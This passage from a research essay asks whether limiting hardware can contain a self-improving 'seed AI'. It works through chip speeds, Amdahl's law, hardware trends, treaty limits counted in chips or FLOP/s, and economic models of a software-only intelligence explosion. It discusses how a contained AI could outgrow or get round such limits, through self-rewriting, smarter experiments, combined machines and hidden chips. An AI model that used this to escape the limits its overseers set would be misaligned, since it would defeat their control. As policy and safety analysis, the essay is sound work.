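| 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 1 |
| 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 | 1 |

At 4 bits, the task would occupy a thirty-fifth of the chip. The Cray-1 worked with 64-bit numbers, and at that precision a Rubin is about 200,000 times as fast. Dividing the Rubin's 4-bit speed by the Cray-1's 64-bit speed would give a ratio of more than 200 million, but that compares two different kinds of arithmetic. Estimates of the brain's speed have a related problem. Synapses do not use a number format, so nobody can say which row of the table a figure like 10^15 FLOP/s belongs to.

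Lower precision also saves memory. At 2 bytes per parameter, LaMDA takes up 274 gigabytes. That would still need 12 gaming cards, but it fits on one Rubin, which at that precision is also four times as fast as the example requires. Lower precision reduces accuracy somewhat, but the loss is often small when running a finished model.

### Why many slow chips are not equal to a few fast ones

The formula treats 74,000 Raspberry Pis and 14 gaming cards as equivalent. They would be equivalent only if the task could be divided perfectly among any number of processors, and few tasks can.

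In *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on the speed of computing, Sandberg contrasts a task that is easy to divide among processors with one that is much harder. To add up a long list of numbers, each processor adds one pair, then half of the processors add the results in pairs, and so on, so a million numbers take about 20 rounds instead of a million steps. Calculating the paths of three bodies that attract each other by gravity is much harder to divide, because their positions at each moment depend on their positions just before. The longest chain of steps that must happen in order is called the critical path, and extra processors can't make a program finish sooner than that chain allows.

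Amdahl's law expresses this as a formula. If a fraction *s* of the work cannot be divided, then *N* processors finish the job faster than one processor by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

This factor never exceeds 1/*s*, however large *N* becomes. If 1% of the work cannot be divided, a million processors are less than 100 times as fast as one. The next table applies the law to the two clusters.

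| Share of work that cannot be divided | Effective speed of 14 RTX 4090s (FLOP/s) | Effective speed of 74,000 Raspberry Pis (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.0 × 10^15 |
| One part in a million | 1.0 × 10^15 | 9.3 × 10^14 |
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.3 × 10^13 |
| 1% | 9.0 × 10^14 | 1.3 × 10^12 |

If 1% of the work can't be split among processors, the gaming cards lose about a tenth of their combined speed, while the Raspberry Pis lose more than 99.8% of theirs. A single gaming card is then about 54 times as fast as all 74,000 Raspberry Pis together.

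This comparison assumes that work that cannot be divided between gaming cards can still use all of one card, which contains thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. The assumption suits a neural network, which has to calculate its layers in order but can do the multiplications within a layer at the same time. If a task had to run one operation at a time, the card's advantage would be much smaller, because the individual units in both machines run at one to three billion cycles a second.

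Under Amdahl's law, doubling the speed of each chip cuts the number needed by more than half. Suppose again that 1% of the work is indivisible and the task needs 10^15 FLOP/s. If all the work could be divided, it would take 50 chips of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 25 chips that were twice as fast. With the indivisible work included, it takes 99 of the slower chips but only 33 of the faster ones. Chips of 10^13 FLOP/s or less can't do the task in any number, because the cluster is always less than 100 times as fast as one chip. A Raspberry Pi falls short of that speed by a factor of about 740.

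#### Delays between chips

Amdahl's law does not include the time processors spend communicating. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and Sandberg notes that optical fibres carry them at about 70% of that speed. If two processors are 100 metres apart, a message and its reply take about a microsecond. In that time a Cray-1 could do about 150 operations, while a Rubin working with 16-bit numbers could do about 4 billion, so the Rubin loses far more computation while it waits. A very fast computer therefore has to be compact, and Sandberg concludes that large, fast systems are hard to synchronise. An owner who replaces thousands of chips with a few can place those few close together.

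The speed at which chips exchange data is a further constraint. According to Nvidia, a Rubin chip exchanges data with its own memory at 19.2 terabytes per second, with other chips in its rack at 3 and with the network outside the rack at 0.45. A calculation that fits on one chip can therefore move data more than 40 times as fast as one that sends it between racks. Machines scattered across the internet have much slower connections still.

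#### Memory bandwidth

Even on a single chip, moving data between memory and the parts that calculate may take longer than the calculations. In the simplified model that Epoch AI uses, each step takes as long as the slower of these two processes. The rate at which data can move is called the memory bandwidth.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the parameters the model uses and do about two operations with each. If one Rubin ran LaMDA at 16-bit precision, reading the parameters would take about 14 milliseconds and the arithmetic about 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. A chip with the same memory bandwidth and a tenth of the FLOP/s would generate tokens just as quickly.

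The owner can use the idle units by running many conversations together, since one reading of the parameters can serve all of them. Epoch AI calculated the effect for Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 chips from Nvidia's previous generation, Blackwell. With requests of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, the rack could handle about 870 conversations at once before arithmetic became the bottleneck, and each batch would take only about 50% longer than a single conversation. With requests of 25,000 tokens, the number falls to 130. These figures are idealised, and the test runs suggested that real chips achieve only about 30% of their advertised bandwidth. Even so, hardware just sufficient for one quick stream of thought may be able to run a hundred or more. An owner who wants to rule out Bostrom's collective superintelligence therefore cannot assume that a small machine runs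 only one mind.

### How quickly the number falls

The speed of AI chips, measured with 16-bit numbers, has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years (Rahman, 2024, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*). The trend for 32-bit numbers is similar. Lower-precision formats and circuits designed for them brought further gains, so the speed developers actually use has risen faster.

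At Rahman's rate, a task that needs 1,000 chips today would need 500 in 2.3 years, fewer than 50 in ten years, and one in 23 years. This simple calculation assumes that the task can be divided perfectly and that memory improves as fast as the processors.

Memory has improved too, but less steadily. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, while the later B200 has 180 gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second. The Rubin has 3.6 times the H100's memory and 5.7 times its bandwidth. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the B300, the last of the Blackwell chips, has 288 gigabytes. The Rubin has the same amount, so moving from the B300 to the Rubin would not reduce the number of chips needed for a program limited by memory size.

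Nvidia projects a larger drop for training. It expects that training a model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month will take a quarter as many Rubin chips as Blackwell chips. This is the manufacturer's own projection for a workload it chose, but it suggests how quickly the count can fall when speed, bandwidth and the links between chips improve together.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, what a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, although the data are consistent with anything from 1.4 to 2.3 years. Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is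 roughly 200 times as powerful, so each dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

Memory could slow this down. High-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that AI chips use, made up about half of the chips' component costs at the start of 2024 and about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Demand then pushed its price up sharply in early 2026. If a dangerous program needed a lot of memory but not much speed, the price of its hardware would probably fall more slowly than the 49% trend implies.

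Physics seems unlikely to end the trend soon. Sandberg calculates that the switches in current computers are about 100,000 times slower than the limit at which molecules would start to break apart. He also fitted past data on computing power per dollar with curves that eventually level off, and obtained a 95% probability of at least another 100,000-fold improvement. A curve fitted to past progress is weak evidence about when progress will stop, and engineers may meet other obstacles long before they reach the limits of chemistry. But anyone who wants a hardware limit to last for decades should expect much faster chips.

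### Limits counted in chips

A limit on the number of chips allows more computing power with each new generation. Suppose a government had limited each computer to 100 AI chips in 2016, with the P100 in mind. On Epoch AI's figures, 100 GB300s would meet that limit and have the computing power of about 20,000 P100s.

Inspectors who count chips can also underestimate how much computing power grows from one quarter to the next. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the manufacturer Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, Google's AI processors, in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The combined computing power of these shipments doubled, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

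An individual owner can keep faster chips from weakening the limit by specifying the model of chip as well as the number. The owner would then have to find an old chip whenever one failed, since a current model would make the machine faster without changing the count. A government would find this harder, because manufacturers stop making old models and a rule would need a separate number for every new one.

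The larger problem is that more people can afford a dangerous quantity of hardware. If the price trend continued for ten years, chips that cost $10 million today would cost less than $200,000. A small firm or a wealthy individual could then buy what now takes the budget of a sizeable company. The hardware also becomes easier to hide. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubins, or one for every 2.5 kilowatts, which is about the power of an electric kettle. At 16-bit precision, one such chip exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s. An inspector looking for 74,000 Raspberry Pis could look for a warehouse, but the electricity used by a single Rubin and its equipment would be hard to distinguish from that of an ordinary office.

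The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is much faster than the growth in an individual chip's speed, so manufacturers are also selling many more chips each year, while the number needed for any fixed task is falling.

### Limits counted in FLOP/s

Treaty writers would have good reason to limit a computer's FLOP/s rather than its number of chips, because such a limit still works when faster processors arrive. If a computer may not exceed *L* FLOP/s, the permitted number of processors is *L*/*p*, which falls as the speed of each processor, *p*, rises. A limit of 10^14 FLOP/s at 32-bit precision would allow about 7,400 Raspberry Pis or one RTX 4090, but not even one Rubin.

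The limit has to specify a precision, though, or a builder could pick the most convenient one. Epoch AI uses a measure that corrects for this by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in the format. A Rubin comes to 1.4 × 10^17 at both 4 and 8 bits, but less than half of that at 16 bits and 66 times less at 64 bits. Without the correction, the gap between 4 and 64 bits is more than a thousandfold, so the correction removes most of the discrepancy. A rule that took the highest corrected figure for each chip would leave builders little room to evade the limit.

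A limit in FLOP/s does not cover memory or bandwidth, which can improve while arithmetic speed stays the same. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, but it has 43% more bandwidth and 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. The H200 can therefore hold larger models and generate text faster, but both chips would count equally toward a limit in FLOP/s.

Epoch AI developed an index of how well chips run finished models, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. A regulator tracking only FLOP/s would have missed much of the increase.

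Separate limits on speed, memory and bandwidth would close most of this gap for one chip. A cluster would also need a limit on the links between chips, because those links let the chips work together as a single fast machine. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that manufacturers' datasheets list peak speeds, and describes a measure used to rank supercomputers that reflects their internal connections as well as their calculations.

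People could still combine computers that each obeyed the limit, so Cogliati suspects the legal limit would have to be at least a thousand times lower than the dangerous level. If 10^15 FLOP/s were dangerous, no computer could exceed 10^12, which would ban the RTX 4090 but permit the Raspberry Pi. The right margin depends on how many machines a builder can connect and how well the task divides. A thousand machines at the limit would reach the dangerous level only if the task divided perfectly. If 1% of the work could not be divided, they would reach about a tenth of that level, and adding more machines would hardly help. But 74,000 Raspberry Pis could reach it if less than one part in a million of the work was indivisible, so a thousandfold margin is too small for tasks that divide almost perfectly.

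As processors get faster, a fixed limit in FLOP/s that once affected only a few supercomputers can come to cover gaming cards and then cheap hobbyist boards, even if the dangerous level of computing power stays the same. Cogliati's proposal, for a world that still ran AI on supercomputers, would probably restrict desktop computers to substantially less computing power than a Raspberry Pi 4B. If better software lowers the dangerous level, the limit has to come down as well.

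## Whether self-improvement stalls when the hardware is fixed

Limits on speed, memory and bandwidth stop a seed AI from benefiting from newer chips, but the AI can still rewrite its own programs. The third premise of the containment argument is that better software cannot make up for missing hardware. Whether this is true depends on how far self-improvement can go, and on whether it stalls or becomes a software-only intelligence explosion, in which it accelerates while the hardware stays fixed.

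### A model of AI research

Economists have long studied how the stock of existing ideas affects the discovery of new ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt one of their standard models to AI research:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, or how much capability a program gets from a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves.
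- *θ* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- *φ* says whether improvements get easier or harder to find. If φ is 1, the same research effort raises *A* by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as *A* grows.
- *K* is the compute available for experiments and *L* is the amount of thinking that goes into research, which economists call labour. The function *F* combines them into a single research effort, and doubling both doubles the effort.
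- *λ*, which is at most 1, is a penalty for working in parallel. If λ is 0.5, doubling the research effort makes progress only about 41% faster.

The feedback enters through the labour term. Whitfill and Wu suppose that somebody invents an AI that can do everything a human AI researcher does. Labour is then:

L = H + A × K_inf / c

Here *H* is the number of human researchers, *K_inf* is the compute set aside for running AI researchers, and *c* determines how much of that compute each AI researcher needs. When *A* doubles, the same hardware runs twice as many AI researchers, who can look for the next improvement.

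The model therefore describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that infinite copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. To conclude that superintelligence would result, Whitfill and Wu must also assume that an AI's intelligence keeps increasing without limit as training becomes more efficient.

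### When the model explodes

Whether research accelerates on fixed hardware depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. The table below gives Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion at each level of σ. The last two columns apply these conditions to an invented example in which φ is 0.7, λ is 0.5, and γ, the weight of compute in the research effort, is two-thirds. In this example, AI does nearly all the research and the first doubling of *A* takes six months.

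| σ | Condition for an explosion | Each doubling of *A* takes | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ > 1 | 23% longer than the last | 15 years |
| Equal to 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 10% longer than the last | 8 years |
| Above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 13% less time than the last | 3 years |

When σ is below 1, thinking and compute are complements, so fixed compute puts a ceiling on research effort, however much thinking is added. A million AI researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting for results. Once research effort stops growing, progress can accelerate only if φ is above 1. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

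When σ is exactly 1, the effort has no ceiling, but extra thinking raises it less and less. In the example, 1% more thinking raises the research effort by a third of 1%. When σ is above 1, enough thinking can replace additional compute altogether, perhaps because researchers choose their experiments so well that they need very few. The effort then grows in proportion to *A*, so an explosion requires only that φ and λ add up to more than 1.

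The example also shows that an owner may gain little if the AI fails to meet the condition. With σ below 1, progress keeps slowing but never stops, and the AI still becomes a thousand times more efficient in 15 years. The containment argument holds only if self-improvement stops short of superintelligence, which a slowdown does not guarantee.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If σ is 1, a firm responds to a halving of compute's relative price by buying twice as much compute per employee, so the share of its budget spent on compute stays the same. If σ is above 1, it buys more than twice as much.

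The firms increased their compute per employee so much that the estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. If that estimate is right, thinking is a very good substitute for compute, and a software-only explosion is plausible.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning trials about as large as the firm's biggest training runs, because small experiments may reveal little about a very large model. Their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

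The two results differ because the price of a FLOP fell, while training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose, even relative to wages. Throughout, the firms spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the price of compute is measured per FLOP, that looks like a switch to a cheaper substitute, but if it is measured per experiment, it looks like paying more for something the firms could not do without.

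The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu have only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Their staff figures do not separate researchers from other employees, and they compiled many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every firm's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio taken from a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

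This assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so the firms could not have appeared to respond to a change in the price of experiments even if they did. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but an error in the ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the true ratio changed over the decade.

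The estimate for raw compute also depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated them another way, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, but the two estimates are on opposite sides of the threshold of 1. The lower estimate has a standard error of 0.10, so the true value could easily be 1.

### Delay or prevention

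A conclusion about hardware limits that does not depend on σ also follows from the model in a few steps, though Whitfill and Wu do not draw it.

Suppose that AI does all the research, so that *H* is zero, and that the owner multiplies all the hardware by a factor *s*. If the owner keeps a hundredth of it, *s* is 0.01. The compute for experiments becomes *sK*. The compute for running AI researchers also shrinks by the factor *s*, so at any given level of *A* the labour becomes *sL*. Since *F* doubles when both its inputs double, it likewise shrinks in proportion when both shrink:

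F(sK, sL) = s × F(K, L)

The rate of improvement is therefore s^λ times what it was, at every level of *A*. The AI makes the same series of improvements, but each takes s^(−λ) times as long. Whitfill and Wu have not estimated λ, and the next table shows this factor for several values of it.

| Hardware the owner keeps | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1.8 times as long | 3.2 times | 10 times |
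| A hundredth | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| A millionth | 32 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

With λ at 0.5, a hundredfold cut makes self-improvement ten times slower. In the earlier example with σ above 1, a thousandfold improvement would take 29 years instead of three. But *s* does not appear in any of the conditions for an explosion, so software that would have exploded in a data centre will also explode on the smaller machine, only later. A moderate limit therefore only delays the explosion, though one severe enough to turn one year into a thousand would be as good as prevention for most purposes.

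*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the strength of the feedback loop and the rising difficulty of further progress from the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. This fits the result from the Whitfill and Wu model, in which a hardware limit affects only the timing.

The model leaves out several things that would change the length of the delay. If people still do some of the research, the limit does not slow them down, so the delay is shorter at first. The delay also depends on how the hardware is limited. The parameter λ describes the benefit of having more researchers at once, so it applies when the owner removes 99 out of 100 chips. If the owner instead replaces each chip with one that is a hundred times slower, every step of the AI's thinking takes a hundred times as long, and the delay could be close to a hundredfold even if λ is 0.5.

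Training could cause an even longer wait. In the model, the AI benefits from each improvement immediately, but a system built like today's would often have to train a successor first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months, and identifies this as the main delay in the software loop. On a hundredth of the hardware, the same training run would take 25 years. The wait could be shorter, because the AI would have a strong incentive to find improvements that needed no retraining or to train smaller models.

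A limit may cause less delay under the version of the model with near-frontier experiments. Cutting the hardware a hundredfold makes the AI's largest possible training run a hundred times smaller, but near-frontier experiments shrink by the same factor, so the AI can run as many of them as before. It does lose the chance to test its ideas at a larger scale. It also has less labour, but this hardly matters if labour is already plentiful and experiments are the bottleneck. A tighter limit therefore does little to slow research in the version that makes an explosion least likely.

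The equations leave out two situations in which a hardware limit can prevent self-improvement rather than just delay it. In the first, the machine has too little memory to run even one AI researcher. The formula for *L* allows a tenth of a researcher, which makes sense if the machine is slow, since the AI can think at a tenth of the speed, but not if the program doesn't fit in memory. In the second, software can become only so efficient, which puts a ceiling on *A*. The hardware then determines where self-improvement ends as well as how long it takes.

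### The case for compute as the bottleneck

Researchers can rarely tell whether a change to an AI model's design will help without testing it, and tests use compute. A large number of AIs doing this research could write the code for an experiment almost instantly, but they would still have to wait for it to run. As they used up the easy improvements, each new one would take more experiments to find. Once they had removed the waste from their experiments, progress on fixed hardware would slow down.

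Researchers at Epoch AI quantified this argument using an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and machinery is about 0.7. They argued that if AI research were similar, a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning by calculating a maximum speed for each value of σ, which is how many times faster than today software could improve if researchers had unlimited thinking but only today's compute. The calculation gives thinking and compute equal weight.

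| σ | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No maximum |

Davidson had heard that economists' estimates of σ mostly correspond to maximum speed-ups of 2 to 100 times. When σ is close to 1, the maximum is very sensitive to its exact value, so a small measurement error could make the difference between predicting a modest acceleration and predicting an enormous one.

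Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the returns to research, *r*, which in the notation used here is λ / (1 − φ). If *r* is above 1, doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. This is the same as Whitfill and Wu's condition for σ above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* summarises their findings. The best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it strengthens the program. From this data, Erdil and his colleagues estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly too low for an explosion, but the uncertainty is too large to rule one out. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, their middle estimates were above 1, but each rested on a single average growth rate.

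Even the figure for Stockfish may overstate how much a system with fixed hardware could improve. It measures research effort by the number of tests, and every test uses compute. If the developers had found more ideas but couldn't run more tests, the program would presumably have improved less. According to Epoch AI, software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates, possibly because better hardware lets people explore more complex ideas. If so, software progress could falter once the hardware stopped improving.

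Ho and Whitfill estimated the size of this effect at OpenAI. Between 2022 and 2025, its compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85, while the efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1. They guessed that compute made up two-thirds of research spending. These figures give an *r* of about 0.96 when compute and labour grow together. If σ is 1 and compute stays fixed, only labour's one-third share counts, so *r* falls to about 0.32. The same adjustment would bring all their estimates below 1, including those for computer vision and reinforcement learning.

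According to *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. A seed AI on a small computer might be unable to discover them and might also have too little hardware to benefit from them, which is another reason to expect a bottleneck.

### The case for smarter experiments

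Davidson accepts that compute may eventually become a bottleneck, but he doubts that we can predict when from factory data. In the data behind the economists' estimates, the ratio of labour to machinery typically varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would multiply AI labour by many powers of ten. Bottlenecks also tend to be weaker in estimates that cover longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that people eventually invent new methods of production to suit whatever they have plenty of. In a factory this can take years, but Davidson thinks fast AIs could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

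The economists' estimates also concern larger numbers of workers, not cleverer ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. A seed AI might far exceed the best human researcher, and the manufacturing data don't show how much compute that could save.

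Davidson gives most weight to the argument that AI researchers could get more from each unit of compute. They could run smaller experiments and use the results to predict what would happen at a larger scale. They could also design experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the software run faster. Some improvements might need no large experiments at all, such as better ways for a finished model to use tools or check its own work. A bottleneck would have to block all of these routes to prevent faster progress. A σ of 0.7 implies that even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold, which Davidson therefore finds implausible.

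He also mentions that, in the extreme case, AIs with unlimited thinking could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so compute for running experiments cannot be strictly necessary. This does not help a seed AI under a hardware limit, because its thinking uses the same processors, and working through an experiment in thought would take far more compute than running it.

More efficient software should also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the supply of experiments would not stay fixed even if the hardware did. In the Whitfill and Wu model, this would mean replacing *K* with *A* × *K*. Both inputs to research would then grow in step with *A*, and the condition for an explosion would be φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ, so the loop could accelerate even if thinking and experiments were perfect complements.

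This reply fails if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training run. Better software makes those experiments more powerful, but the hardware can still run only the same number of them. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute over the past ten years, so the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it has. This is probably his best evidence, but it is not conclusive, because the number of researchers and the total amount of compute also grew quickly over that period, and either could have made up for the drop in experiments.

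Davidson himself guesses that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, in which case the bottleneck would hardly matter until AI labour was around 100,000 times the human contribution. He puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10–40%, defining it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware. If λ is 0.5, the earlier derivation suggests that an explosion that would take a year in a large data centre would take ten years on a hundredth of the hardware.

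Other estimates from the same group are somewhat higher. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates about 1.2 doublings of software for each doubling of thinking, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and gives a probability of about 50% that the loop would accelerate. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are judgements based on very uncertain inputs, and the range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both progress that soon stalls and progress that accelerates sharply.

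*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads quickly enough. This result is less relevant to a hardware limit than it sounds, because the paper's model includes an economy that grows richer and pays for more research, while a contained AI cannot spend its earnings on chips.

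Ho and Whitfill think little more can be learned from the existing data. They propose giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of compute and comparing how much progress they make. They also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The results would help show whether a hardware limit would work, since it is most likely to work if small experiments reveal little about large ones.

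### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a value of σ by asking how much each improvement in AI currently speeds up research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They take the return to research to be 1, because research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The index rises by about 6.5 times any proportional gain in efficiency, so a 10% gain adds a little over half a point. For the loop to sustain acceleration without more compute or people, each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

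Cunningham and colleagues estimate that productivity has actually risen by about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, so the loop has a little over half the strength it would need. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker.

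But an average over more than a year could hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to keep rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also report OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. All these figures come from companies with vast data centres.

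A different test suggests that current AI agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors spent about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% gain, but their returns fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to people who quickly pick the low-hanging apples and then cannot reach the rest. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence even about the agents METR tested, and a better agent might find the harder improvements.

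Self-improvement could also accelerate, but only temporarily. Suppose a program has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and the AI can improve only one of them. Even if it makes that part infinitely efficient, the whole program becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which end when the part that the AI cannot improve uses most of the compute. They also think an AI could become much better at optimising algorithms, where it can easily check its results, without improving as much at messier tasks. Such a system might temporarily meet the condition for an explosion and still fall short of superintelligence.

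### A ceiling on software

For some problems, mathematicians can prove a limit on how efficient software can be. A program that sorts a million items by comparing them two at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most about 19 million. Even a superintelligence couldn't improve much on that unless it sorted without comparing pairs of items. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that runs an AI model on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double that speed.

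Yampolskiy extends this reasoning to self-improvement in general. Checkers programs can already play perfectly from the opening position, so a more intelligent player could not get better results. He also appeals to complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. Most researchers in the field believe, though nobody has proved, that the computation needed to solve many important problems exactly grows very rapidly with the size of the problem. Yampolskiy argues that if they are right, better answers to those problems will require more hardware.

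In 2002, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described a single program for all well-defined problems and proved that it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program anyone could prove correct, plus some overheads. Ignoring the overheads, an AI that used Hutter's program would have only a factor of five left to gain. But the overheads include a search through an enormous number of possible proofs, so nobody can use the program in practice. Nearly all the room for improvement in real software is in overheads that the factor of five leaves out.

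None of these results establishes how much hardware a superintelligence needs. Complexity theory mostly concerns exact answers to the hardest cases, while scientists and engineers usually manage with good approximations. Nobody has solved chess, for instance, but small programs beat every human player. An AI could likewise outdo people in almost every field without solving any problem that is provably too hard for its hardware.

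A ceiling could also depend on the hardware itself. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, and they illustrate what this could mean with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here *C* is capability, *T* is training compute and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms help until *A* reaches *T*, and after that capability stays at *T*². A hundredfold cut in hardware would then lower the ceiling ten-thousandfold, so a hardware limit would be far more effective than the Whitfill and Wu model implies. However, researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines only because they had large machines. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI improving itself on fixed compute might look for algorithms that made ever better use of small training runs, so rapid self-improvement could still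 happen.

The only numerical estimate of how much more efficient software could become is in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. Forethought assumes that the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29 FLOP to train. A person learns with about 10^24 FLOP, so matching the brain's efficiency would reduce the computation by a factor of 100,000. Forethought guesses that software could then become ten million times more efficient than the brain, a trillionfold improvement in all. If these figures are right, a human-level AI could be trained with 10^17 FLOP, which a Raspberry Pi could perform in about three months if the program fitted in its memory. Forethought is very uncertain about the gains beyond the brain's efficiency, and the brain is evidence only that the first factor of 100,000 is possible.

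If there is a ceiling on how much software can improve, the owner has to limit the hardware enough that even the best possible software could not reach superintelligence on it. If software could improve only a thousandfold, the limit would have to be about a thousand times lower than the hardware on which the first dangerous AI could run. If it could improve a trillionfold, the owner would have to go from something like a top-ten supercomputer to something like a Commodore 64.

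## How much more software can get from the same hardware

Nobody knows how much AI software can improve, but researchers have measured how quickly it has improved so far. By most estimates, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls several-fold each year. If a contained AI could keep up that pace, a hardware limit that was safe at first would soon be too high. But the measurements come from an industry whose hardware was growing quickly, and some experiments suggest that these improvements help much less on small computers.

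### Measuring the gain

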